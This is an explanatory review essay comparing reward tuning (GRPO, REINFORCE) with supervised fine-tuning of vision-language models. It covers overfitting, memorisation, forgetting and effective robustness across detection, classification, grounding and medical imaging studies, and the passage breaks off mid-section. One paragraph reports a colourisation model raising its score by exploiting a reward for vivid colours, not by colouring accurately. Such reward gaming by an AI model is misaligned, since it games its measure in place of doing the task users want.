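# Does reward tuning make vision models overfit less than supervised training?

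## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large, general collection of images and text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as naming the object in a photograph, locating an object in a scene or steering a robot arm.

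Fine-tuning takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example pairs an input with a target output, and training raises the probability that the model produces that target. In reward tuning, a use of reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers, and training raises or lowers the probability of each according to its score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reward-tuning algorithm, compares each answer with the others sampled for the same input.

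Many researchers have reported that models hold up better after reward tuning than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the test images or instructions differ from those in training. The best-known paper to make this claim is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). People often say that reward-tuned models "overfit less", but that phrase can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

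### Photographs and drawings

In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with reward tuning on a simple task. They took 100 photographs from each of 100 object classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They first gave Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, a short round of SFT on 400 examples. They then tuned one copy of the resulting model with SFT and another with GRPO, for about one pass through the remaining photographs.

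They then tested both copies on new photographs of the same classes. This is in-distribution (ID) data, meaning test data drawn like the training data. They also used two out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets, which differ from the training data in a stated way. ImageNet-R holds artistic renditions of objects, such as drawings and paintings. ImageNet-A holds natural photographs that its makers selected because an older classifier got them wrong. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the accuracies in per cent were these:

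| | New photographs (ID) | Artistic renditions (OOD) | Hard photographs (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.26 | 57.32 | 41.13 |
| After SFT | 93.70 | 49.58 | 39.14 |
| After GRPO | 90.80 | 51.38 | 43.65 |

GRPO scores higher than SFT on both out-of-distribution sets, by 1.8 points on the renditions and 4.5 on the hard photographs, and 2.9 points lower on ordinary photographs. This fits the claim, but on the renditions GRPO only did less harm, as it lowered the starting model's accuracy by 5.9 points and SFT lowered it by 7.7. On the hard photographs, GRPO improved on the starting model by 2.5 points, while SFT fell 2 points below it.

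### Four things that "less overfit" can mean

Overfitting usually means fitting features of the training examples that do not carry over to new examples of the same task. It is usually measured as the gap between accuracy on the training examples and accuracy on fresh ID examples. A model that correctly labels 99% of its training photographs and 94% of new ones has a gap of 5 points. This gap can't be calculated from the table because all of its accuracies come from test images. However, SFT gave the higher accuracy on new photographs, which would be unexpected if it had overfitted badly in this sense.

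Memorisation is narrower. It means reproducing particular training labels or outputs without a rule that would produce them for new inputs. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition for labels that later work has adopted. For a training example with input x and label y, the score is

mem = Pr[model predicts y for x, trained with the example] − Pr[model predicts y for x, trained without it].

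Suppose a training set contains one odd photograph of a crane. If 95% of models trained on the full set label it correctly, but only 20% do when it is left out of training, the photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.75. Most of the models' success on it comes from having seen its label in training. Averaged over the training set, the score equals the expected gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new examples (strictly, the latter is for a model trained on one fewer example), so it connects memorisation to overfitting. But the average doesn't show how memorisation is distributed, since a gap of 5 points could come from a slight dependence on every example or from complete memorisation of one label in twenty.

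Retraining a model once for every example would take far too much computation. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) describes and uses the usual alternative, which is to train models on many random subsets so that each example is present in some and absent from others. Planting wrong labels is a test that takes less computation. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) points out that a model has to memorise an incorrect label to predict it. The same paper notes a theoretical result that some memorisation is necessary for near-optimal accuracy when the data contain many rare cases, so less memorisation is not automatically better.

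Models can still memorise under reward tuning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of text-only models, replaced a share of the correct answers in the scoring key with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Under reward tuning, a Llama model fitted the corrupted answers nearly as fast as the correct ones. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains on clean tests even when up to 70% of the answers were corrupted. How much a model memorises evidently depends on more than whether it is trained with SFT or reward tuning.

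OOD loss is the third meaning, and the one most people have in mind when they look at results on drawings. It can be measured as either the drop from ID accuracy to OOD accuracy or the change in OOD accuracy from the starting model to the tuned one, and the choice matters. In the table, the drop from photographs to renditions is 44 points after SFT, 39 after GRPO and 21 for the starting model, which had the least tuning of the three.

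Forgetting is the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured it as a drop on benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Their language models learned mathematics, science questions or tool use, and the tests for forgetting included common-sense inference and programming. For a robot model that learned to pick up a can, they tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They also trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Without that comparison, a model can appear to forget little because it has learned little.

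Forgetting an old ability differs from failing to perform the new task under new conditions, but a single test set can reflect both. In the photograph study, the starting model could already name 57% of the renditions, so the decline is at least partly forgetting. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many comparisons of SFT and RL test whether a model retains old abilities, not whether it acquires new generalisation.

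Most studies, including some that refer to memorisation, report only OOD loss or forgetting. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to generate near-exact copies of training examples, but their evidence is mainly success on tasks with changed rules or images. A model can fail these tasks without reproducing any training example.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) show in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* that a model can lose OOD ability during SFT without overfitting in the textbook sense. They tracked SFT checkpoints on an arithmetic card game, with the cards described in text. OOD accuracy peaked early and then declined, while loss on ID test examples kept falling. Because the model was still improving on new examples of the trained task, they call the decline OOD forgetting rather than overfitting.

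### Why raw OOD accuracy misleads

Models that do better on ID data usually do better on OOD data as well. Some of any difference between two models on drawings may therefore come from a difference on photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined 204 ImageNet models and found that ordinary test accuracy predicted accuracy on several shifted test sets closely. They proposed effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy above what one would expect from a model's ID accuracy:

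ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

Here β is the OOD accuracy that reference models typically reach at a given ID accuracy. Researchers obtain it by converting each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)), fitting a straight line through the reference models and converting the line's prediction back to an accuracy.

Raw OOD accuracy and effective robustness can rank two models differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose that reference models with 80% accuracy on photographs typically score 50% on drawings, and those with 90% on photographs typically score 64%. After SFT, a model scores 90% on photographs and 62% on drawings. After reward tuning, another copy of the model scores 80% and 55%. The SFT model's raw OOD accuracy is 7 points higher, but its effective robustness is −2 points, compared with +5 for the reward-tuned model.

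The correction can also weaken the case for reward tuning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates results from RL4VLA, a study of robot control. In changed scenes (OOD), success was about 75% after RL and 55% after SFT. In scenes like those used in training (ID), it was about 94% and 78%. RL led by about 20 points OOD and 16 points ID, so some of its apparent robustness is probably just better mastery of the task.

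A model's effective robustness depends on which test set counts as ID, a problem that *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses. For VLMs, ID and OOD are defined only by the fine-tuning data, so drawings can count as OOD even though pretraining may well have included plenty of them. High effective robustness also doesn't make a model useful, since the model can still score poorly on every test set.

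A worse problem for this comparison is that effective robustness changes during fine-tuning. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured it in pretrained image classifiers after every pass through the fine-tuning data. It rose, peaked partway through and then shrank. By the end it had vanished on one shifted version of ImageNet, though some remained on ImageNet-R. A model may therefore look less overfit only because it is at an earlier stage of fitting the new data. Effective robustness corrects for ID accuracy but not for this difference in stage.

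The photograph study allows a rough check. On a straight line from the starting model to the SFT model, the point where accuracy on photographs equals GRPO's 90.8% corresponds to 51.0% on the renditions. GRPO scored 51.4%, so for this model and this test, having fitted less could account for nearly the whole advantage. That explanation works much less well for the hard photographs, where the line gives 39.5% and GRPO scored 43.7%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO lies about 2.4 points above the line on renditions and 1 point above it on hard photographs.

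This is only arithmetic on a few published numbers, and SFT's scores may not change in a straight line. Lu and colleagues also found that GRPO's accuracy on renditions fell sharply between steps 300 and 400 of a 600-step run, so a difference of a point or two may depend on when training stopped. A proper comparison would save many SFT checkpoints and use one that matches the reward-tuned model's ID accuracy. Even then, choosing an early checkpoint will not always make SFT look better. Ren and colleagues found that when text-only models were trained on long worked solutions, scores outside the training subject first fell and then recovered, ending above the starting level on several tests.

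### What it would mean to learn the task goal

The more ambitious reading of the claim is that reward tuning teaches a model what the task is for. To make this testable, we define the task goal as what the task requires, as distinct from features that merely accompany it in the training data. A model has learned the task goal to the extent that its behaviour still follows that goal when those features no longer accompany it. This definition does not require the model to want anything or represent a goal internally.

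A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. If every training photograph of a crane (the bird) shows water, water is a possible shortcut for "crane". A model that relies on it will do well on new photographs from the same source, so its training–test gap can be tiny. Photographs of a crane in a car park, or of a different bird on a lake, would test whether the model relies on water.

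In the card game used by Chu and colleagues, the player must combine the values of four cards to reach 24. In one version, the training images show only black suits and the test images only red ones, although colour doesn't affect a card's value. In another, the instructions count the jack, queen and king all as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A model that follows the instructions should adjust, while one that has learned to count every picture card as 10 will continue to do so. Training gave it no reason to do otherwise, because both habits produced the same answers.

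Drawings are a less precise test because they change texture, colour, background and outline all at once. A failure may mean that the model relied on a shortcut or just that it could not make out the object. A model that names a drawn crane correctly may have learned the task, or fine-tuning may have preserved something it already knew.

### The rival explanations

If reward-tuned models do hold up better, one possible reason is that they learn the goal of the task. Reward tuning scores answers by whether they succeed, without prescribing their exact form, which might favour behaviour that serves that goal. The regularisation explanation is that reward tuning keeps the model close to its starting point because, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue, it trains on outputs the model already has some probability of producing. Lu and colleagues favour the filtering explanation, which is that GRPO learns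 almost nothing from an example when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and so skips the hard examples that cause the harm in SFT.

Differences in training data are another possible explanation. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found with text-only models that SFT generalised about as well as RL once it had as many sampled answers to learn from. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain SFT can match or beat RL given suitable data. The reward-tuned model may also simply have fitted its training data less by the time researchers test it. These explanations can overlap. For instance, leaving out the hardest examples would probably also keep a model closer to where it started.

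## How reward tuning works and why it might teach the task

### From target outputs to scores

A VLM produces its answer one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but in some detection models it stands for a position in the image. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image, the instruction and the tokens so far.

SFT minimises the loss

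L_SFT(θ) = −E_(x,y)∼D [ Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π_θ for the probabilities the model assigns with them. The pair (x, y) is an input and its target output from the training set D, y_t is the t-th token of the target, and y_<t is the tokens before it. E denotes the average over the training set. The loss is zero when every target token has probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability of any target token approaches zero.

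Reward tuning maximises the expected reward,

J(θ) = E_x∼D, y∼π_θ(·|x) [ r(x, y) ].

In this formula, y is an answer the model samples for the input x, and r(x, y) is the score of that answer. The training set may contain correct answers, but they affect the model only through the score.

Training needs the gradient of this quantity, written ∇, which is the direction of change in the parameters that increases it fastest. Many useful scores, such as the number of objects a model has found, have no usable gradient of their own. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, gets round this with the identity that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

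∇J(θ) = E[ (r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ].

The formula needs only the numerical value of the score. The baseline b is a reference score, such as the score of another answer sampled for the same input. Training raises the probability of answers that score above b and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Subtracting b makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the average gradient as long as b does not depend on y, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is zero.

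*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, points out that SFT and reward tuning both follow a weighted gradient of the log-probability of outputs. SFT uses outputs from a dataset and gives them all a weight of 1, while reward tuning uses the model's own outputs and derives their weights from the score.

Reward tuning and SFT are most similar when the score is 1 for a single correct answer y* and 0 for everything else. The expected reward on an example is then π_θ(y* | x), and its gradient is π_θ(y* | x) ∇ log π_θ(y* | x), which is the SFT gradient multiplied by the probability the model already gives the correct answer. So if a model answers with a bare label, REINFORCE on average pushes it in the same direction as SFT on each example, but with a different weight. An example the model gets right 1% of the time has a hundredth of the weight it has in SFT.

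### What GRPO adds

GRPO takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same input. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question, and Lu and colleagues sampled eight for each photograph. If the G answers in a group have scores r_1, …, r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With two right and two wrong, the advantages are 1 and −1. When all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, which is the basis of the filtering explanation.

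The full objective, which training maximises, is

J_GRPO(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_i,t A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρ_i,t is the current probability of its t-th token divided by that token's probability when it was sampled. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. Once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a good token, or falls below 1 − ε for a bad one, that token stops contributing to updates until the model samples a new group.

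The last term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the model before reward tuning. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* and Lu and colleagues both used 0.04. The penalty is optional, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set β to zero. Anyone who attributes the robustness of reward-tuned models to their closeness to the starting model therefore has to say whether this term or something else in the training keeps them close.

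### Why a score can follow the task more closely than a label

The best argument that reward tuning favours the task over the details of the labels comes from object detection, in which a model has to draw a box around each object. Many models write a box as four tokens for the left, top, right and bottom edges, each a whole number (or "bin") from 0 to 999. The usual measure of a predicted box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

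Suppose the correct box is (100, 100, 300, 300), and three imaginary models are certain of the first three numbers but not of the last:

| | Probability of 300 | Remaining probability | SFT loss | Expected IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.7 on 301 | 1.20 | 0.997 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.7 on 900 | 1.20 | 0.475 |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.6 on 900 | 0.92 | 0.550 |

The SFT loss depends only on the probability of the exact target, so it doesn't measure how far off a wrong box is. Model A misses by one bin, which hardly anyone would notice, while model B often draws a box four times too large, yet their SFT losses are identical. Model C even has a lower loss than model A, although it is a far worse detector. With IoU as the reward, model A scores far higher than the other two. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for Rex-Omni,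 a detection VLM with 3 billion parameters. When a model writes coordinates as ordinary digits, the number of wrong digits also fails to reflect the size of the error. In an example from *Structuring GUI Elements through Vision Language Models* (2025), 0.58 and 0.85 each differ from 0.88 by one digit, though 0.85 is much closer.

The argument depends on a graded score. *OddGridBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find the odd item in a grid, points out that a reward of 1 for the exact cell and 0 for any other scores a neighbouring cell the same as one on the far side. Its training method instead uses a reward that falls smoothly with distance from the correct cell. In the photograph experiment of Lu and colleagues, an answer counted as correct only if the label matched exactly, so a finer measure of error cannot explain GRPO's lead on the hard photographs.

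GRPO's normalisation can also undo some of the benefit. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences once the model is consistently good on an image. In a group with IoUs of 1, 0.995, 0.995 and 0.25, the two boxes that are one bin off have advantages of 0.57, almost the same as the perfect box. If another near miss replaces the bad box, all three near misses have advantages of −0.58, as though they were failures.

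### Scoring the whole answer

A score can also reflect properties of the whole answer that a token-by-token loss misses. During SFT the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes, and the target fixes the number of boxes. Rex-Omni's targets also list the boxes from left to right, so SFT lowers the probability of a correct list in any other order, even though the order is irrelevant to finding the objects.

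For boxes, Jiang and colleagues used a reward that doesn't depend on order or exact wording. For each of the n correct boxes, they take the IoU of the predicted box that overlaps it most, or zero if that box has the wrong category. They divide the sum of these values by n to get recall, and by m, the number of predicted boxes, to get precision. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two. A duplicate box raises m but not the sum, so it lowers the reward.

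They then examined what GRPO had changed and found that the larger gains came from eliminating gross errors, such as repeated boxes, rather than from placing boxes more precisely. On aerial photographs from VisDrone, the SFT model scored 55.6 and the GRPO model 61.6, but after the researchers deleted repeated boxes from the outputs, the scores were 62.3 and 62.1. On Dense200, a set of crowded scenes, a single box covering nearly the whole image made up 20.5% of the SFT model's predictions and 3.5% of the GRPO model's. Precision changed little on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. On images where both models found the right number of objects and matched each one, the average score over a range of IoU thresholds rose from 63.0 to 63.5, while the score at the strictest threshold fell from 23.5 to 23.3.

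These results suggest that the one-bin-off example matters less than it first appears to, at least for a model already trained with SFT on 22 million examples. They support the broader claim that scoring the complete answer corrects failures that SFT leaves in place. Correcting these failures is still a fairly modest kind of task learning, since a few lines of code can do the same clean-up.

A supervised loss can also treat near misses as better than distant ones. In *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) replaced the single correct token with a target distribution in which each candidate v has a probability proportional to exp(−d(v, y_t)/τ), where d is the distance from the correct token y_t and τ controls how quickly the probability falls off. This distribution is also the exact solution to a reward-tuning problem in which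 each token has a known reward of −d and the model gets a bonus for spreading out its probabilities. The model can therefore learn from the distance without sampling answers. When they fine-tuned Phi3V, a small VLM, to locate objects from descriptions, adding this loss to ordinary SFT improved accuracy by 0.5 to 2.7 points across eight test sets.

Kang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *ExpVG*, found no such benefit. They tried similar smoothed targets on LLaVA-1.5, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, and ordinary single-token targets did better on most tests, whether the model wrote coordinates as decimals or as whole numbers. Perhaps a model that sees enough boxes learns without smoothing that 300 and 301 are close together. If reward tuning is robust mainly because it grades errors by size, supervised losses that do the same should also be robust. Neither paper compared its loss with reward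 tuning on unfamiliar images.

A better score stops training from favouring an exact bin or a particular order of boxes. But it can't rule out shortcuts, because a model that answers "crane" whenever it detects water still gets the full reward if that answer is right on every training image.

### Early evidence from computer vision

In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023), Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google applied this two-stage recipe to a range of vision tasks, training each model by maximum likelihood and then tuning it with REINFORCE. For most tasks, they sampled two outputs per image, one to compute the gradient and one to supply the baseline. Researchers had already used REINFORCE to improve image captions, but the team knew of no earlier work that had optimised rewards for vision tasks with non-text outputs.

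They included no penalty for moving away from the starting model and saw no need for one. They thought this worked partly because the models had already been trained well on likelihood. They thought REINFORCE would probably have failed from scratch because there are so many possible outputs and so few earn any reward.

| Task | Measure | After likelihood training | After reward tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
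| Object detection | Mean average precision (%) | 39.2 | 54.3 |
| Object detection, tuned for recall | Average recall (%) | 54.4 | 68.4 |
| Panoptic segmentation | Panoptic quality (%) | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| Captioning (smaller model) | CIDEr | 120.0 | 134.5 |

Mean average precision (mAP) combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong, across all confidence levels. It is not defined for a single image, so the researchers designed a reward that could be computed for each image. To reward recall, they gave the model one point for each correct box it matched and subtracted 0.3 for each duplicate. For mAP, they averaged this reward over several IoU thresholds and weighted each object class by how often it appears in the training data.

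Only part of the 15-point gain in mAP is due to the reward. A detector has to attach a confidence to each box, and the researchers trained these confidences with a supervised loss, using the measured IoU of the sampled boxes as targets. The gain in recall is better evidence of the reward's effect. The likelihood-trained model was also a weak baseline. Pix2seq, a detector with an image encoder of the same size, had reached 47.1 mAP without reward tuning, by training on shifted boxes and on fake ones added so that the model would predict more boxes.

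Panoptic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class and, where relevant, to a particular object. Panoptic quality adds up the IoUs of the correctly matched segments and divides by the number of matches plus half the number of spurious and missed segments, then averages over classes. The reward was the sum of the matched IoUs minus 0.3 for each unmatched prediction. The model wrote 256 tokens, which another neural network decoded into a picture. The reward can be computed only after this decoding, so it can't easily be divided among the tokens, and a graded supervised loss like that of Chung and colleagues would be hard to substitute. The case for reward tuning is therefore strongest here, although the gain was the smallest, at 3 points. It brought the model just above the 45.8 scored by a likelihood-trained model that worked at higher resolution.

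CIDEr measures how closely a caption's phrases match those in several human captions, giving less weight to phrases that are common in captions generally. For another task, colouring grey photographs, the reward was the share of vividly coloured pixels multiplied by a measure of the variety of hues, with no comparison to the true colours. After 1,000 training steps, the share of vivid pixels had risen from 46% to 97%. Users may want vivid colours, but a grey sky would lower the score even when the real sky was grey. Pinto and colleagues warn that a model may exploit weaknesses in a reward, so a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean that the model understands the task better.

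The study does not show that reward tuning reduces overfitting. For detection, segmentation and captioning, the researchers tuned and tested their models on COCO, so the test images were new but similar to the training images. They did not report accuracy on the training images, so the gap between training and test accuracy is unknown. They also ran no OOD test and had no control model trained for the same number of extra steps with SFT. Detection accuracy on the validation images was still rising slowly late in the run, from 52.3 after 20,000 steps to 53.2 after 60,000, so prolonged tuning showed no sign of hurting performance on new ID images.

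### Choosing among outputs the model can already produce

Pinto and colleagues also sampled 10,000 captions from the model before and after reward tuning to find out where the better captions came from. More than half of the tuned model's captions reached a reward above 125, compared with fewer than 5% before tuning. But the top 1% of captions from the original likelihood-trained model already had very high rewards, so more than about 100 samples per image usually included some excellent captions.

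The likelihood-trained model could not pick out its own good captions. When the researchers selected the caption it gave the highest probability, the reward improved with more samples but stayed well below that of the tuned model, even with 10,000 samples. On this evidence, reward tuning mainly shifted probability towards good captions that the model could already write. The researchers argue that SFT struggles to do this because it is hard to know which bad outputs a model favours without sampling from it.

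*DeepSeekMath* found a similar pattern in a text-only model. After reward tuning, the most common of several sampled answers was more likely to be correct, but the chance that at least one of them was correct did not rise. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) hints at the same pattern inside VLMs that act as agents. Reward tuning improved how they used visual information but did little to change what the vision encoder represents.

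If reward tuning works this way, its good results on drawings may owe much to abilities the model gained in pretraining. The model could still have learned the task goal if its way of choosing among possible answers carries over to new conditions. Testing it on more COCO photographs can't show whether that happens.

Reweighting may not fully explain the gains from reward tuning on harder tasks. Jiang and colleagues sampled eight outputs per image from their SFT detector and used the correct boxes to choose the best. On COCO this scored 72.6, slightly above the GRPO model's 72.0. On Dense200 it scored only 50.6, against 78.4 for GRPO, and they conclude that GRPO improves the predictions themselves in complex scenes. But they sampled at a high temperature, which makes outputs more random, and this weakens the comparison. The SFT model's single most likely output on Dense200 scored 60.2, higher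 than the best of the eight. The randomness evidently degraded the long lists of boxes that crowded scenes require. Sampling more outputs at a lower temperature would better show what the SFT model could already do.

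## Evidence from classification, detection and grounding

Several groups have compared reward tuning with SFT on naming objects, drawing boxes around them and finding the object that a phrase describes (grounding), and nearly all report that reward tuning did better. The strength of this evidence depends on details missing from the headline numbers. If reward tuning beats SFT but not the starting model, it has only done less harm. If nobody adjusted the learning rate and length of training for SFT, it may have lost because those settings were poor. If only the reward-tuned model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning may explain the gain. And if each method was run only once, we can't tell a real difference from luck.

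### A few labelled images per class

*Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tuned Qwen2-VL, an open VLM, on very small training sets. For classification, it used four datasets with many similar classes: flowers, pet breeds, aircraft and cars. The reward was 1 for the right class name and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus for giving reasoning and an answer in the required format. SFT used only the labels as targets.

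The 2-billion-parameter model started with an average accuracy of 56.0% on new images. With one training image per class, reward tuning raised this to 80.3%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered it to 51.7%. With 16 images per class, accuracy was 85.3% after reward tuning and 64.0% after SFT. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so these results are in-distribution.

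The SFT baseline also looks faulty on cars, one of the four collections. After SFT on 16 photographs of each of 196 kinds of car, the model recognised 41.5% of new photographs of the same kinds, down from 56.8% before training. Ordinary overfitting would rarely make a model that much worse at the task it trained on, so a bad learning rate or a mismatch in answer format seems more likely. Cars account for nearly two-thirds of the average gap between the methods at 16 images per class, while the gap on aircraft was only 3.3 points.

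The reward-tuned model reached 93.8% on cars after training on a single photograph of each kind. One photograph is hardly enough to teach a model to tell one kind of car from 195 others, so the starting model had probably learned most of them already. GRPO also provides no signal about the right name unless at least one sampled answer contains it. Much of the gain may therefore come from training the model to give names it had already learned in the form the test accepts.

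The detection results also suggest that reward tuning needs fewer examples. Liu and colleagues trained the starting model with each method for 200 steps on eight COCO categories. With two images per category, mAP was 19.6 for the starting model, 21.0 after SFT and 41.5 after reward tuning. They ran a similar test on anime pictures of mythical creatures. This was also an in-distribution test, although they call it out-of-domain, because the training pictures showed the same creatures. Reward tuning's lead over SFT shrank from 35 points with four images per category to 12 with sixteen. Training for the same number of steps may also not suit both methods equally well.

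### Categories missing from training

A better test of generalisation is whether a detector tuned on some categories improves on others. Liu and colleagues tuned Qwen2-VL on 6,000 annotations from 65 COCO categories and tested it on 15 others. The reward combined the average IoU of the predicted boxes with a term that favours high confidence in boxes that match an object and low confidence in the rest. On the new categories, the smaller model's mAP rose from 9.8 to 31.3 with reward tuning and to 13.6 with SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 26.3; reward tuning raised its mAP to 35.8, while SFT lowered it to 25.7.

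They attribute the difference to a deep understanding of the task, as opposed to memorising the data, but their scores on the 65 training categories don't support that contrast. SFT raised the smaller model's mAP on these categories from 6.0 to 7.8 and left the larger one's at 17.5, while reward tuning brought them to 20.6 and 25.4. A model that had overfit to the training categories would do well on them and badly on new ones, but these SFT models hardly improved on either. So the experiment is good evidence that reward tuning can teach a detection skill that extends to new categories, but poor evidence that SFT can't.

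A further test used 13 rare categories from LVIS, another detection dataset. The smaller model's mAP was 2.7 at the start, 7.6 after SFT and 20.7 after reward tuning, and the larger model's was 15.7, 24.0 and 30.4. The 30.4 may be unreliable. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained on examples of six rare LVIS categories, four of which are also in this test. The larger reward-tuned model's scores on those four are identical to the decimal place in both experiments, although its training data should have differed. Liu and colleagues may have copied scores between tables or tested the same model twice. If they tested the same model, it may already have been trained on some of these categories.

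Jungo and Fischer (2025), in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, designed a test that separates learned habits from instruction following. They tuned Llama-3.2-Vision, an open VLM with 11 billion parameters, on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents from tobacco lawsuits. They trained it on ten of the 16 classes and held back six, including invoices and emails. At test time, the prompt listed all 16 classes, only the ten training classes, or only the six held-back ones. For example, if the document is a memo, which is a training class, and the prompt lists only the six held-back classes, a model that follows the instructions has to pick one of the six, however poor the fit, while a model that has only learned to sort documents into the ten training classes will answer "memo".

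Jungo and Fischer conclude that reward tuning tends to generalise better across their tests, which also included a switch between page images and extracted text. However, "unseen" here only means absent from fine-tuning. Invoices and emails almost certainly appear in a large VLM's pretraining data, so the test mainly measures whether tuning damages an ability the model already had.

### Documents and X-rays from new sources

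Jungo and Fischer also trained on 1,600 RVL-CDIP images from all 16 classes and tested on 1,002 more recent documents, many of them created digitally. The reward gave 1 point for the right class and up to 1.5 for putting reasoning and an answer in the required format, whereas SFT trained the model to answer with just the class. On the old RVL-CDIP scans (ID), accuracy was 85.6% after SFT and 77.5% after reward tuning. On the newer documents (OOD), it was 94.2% after SFT and 96.2% after reward tuning.

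The 2-point lead is about 20 documents, and Jungo and Fischer give only one score per method. They suspect that unstable training held back the reward-tuned model on the scans. Both models did better OOD than ID, perhaps because the newer pages are cleaner and because roughly one in eight RVL-CDIP labels is wrong, so some correct answers are marked as errors. The comparison doesn't include the starting model, so it can't show whether reward tuning improved accuracy on newer documents or just reduced it less than supervised training did, because it fitted the scans less closely.

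Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, found the opposite pattern in medicine. They trained MedGemma-4B, a VLM with medical pretraining, to list the findings in chest X-rays. They first used SFT on 2,000 X-rays with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5, then GRPO on 1,000 more, with rewards for matching the labelled findings. GRPO raised the score on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection by 23% but lowered it by 19% on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model wrote out its reasoning in both stages, so reasoning text alone can't explain the change. A penalty on KL divergence almost four times as strong as the one Lu and colleagues used didn't prevent the drop on the NIH X-rays.

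Both test sets came from hospitals that supplied no training images, but they differ in their labels. The training labels follow the CheXpert scheme, while NIH labelled its X-rays by a separate procedure. GRPO may have taught the model to match one labelling scheme more than to read X-rays better. The experiment doesn't settle which method is better, because each test set had only about 500 X-rays and no version of the model received extra SFT in place of GRPO. But it shows that reward tuning can reduce accuracy on new data even as it raises a benchmark score.

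This changed the hospital and labels but not the imaging type. On imaging types, Berger and colleagues cite MedVLM-R1, a VLM whose developers used GRPO to improve its answers to questions about MRI, CT and X-ray images.

### Harder questions and unfamiliar scenes

Grounding provides the clearest case in which SFT reduces a model's ability while reward tuning improves it. RefCOCO and two related datasets pair everyday photographs with short phrases that each describe one object. LISA's questions require some inference. For example, given a photograph of a formal dinner, the model has to find the item that would mark each guest's seat (a place card).

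Liu and colleagues trained and tested on LISA, using 239 training images. For the smaller Qwen2-VL, the average IoU was 26.9 at the start, 28.3 after SFT and 37.6 after reward tuning. For the larger one, it was 40.4, 39.1 and 43.9, respectively. VLM-R1, an open project for reward tuning of VLMs, used a harder test by training on RefCOCO and testing on LISA. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding*, built on VLM-R1's code and ran GRPO four times on each of three models. They trained on 5,600 examples, with IoU and correct formatting as the reward. They tested on LISA and RefGTA, which consists of video game scenes.

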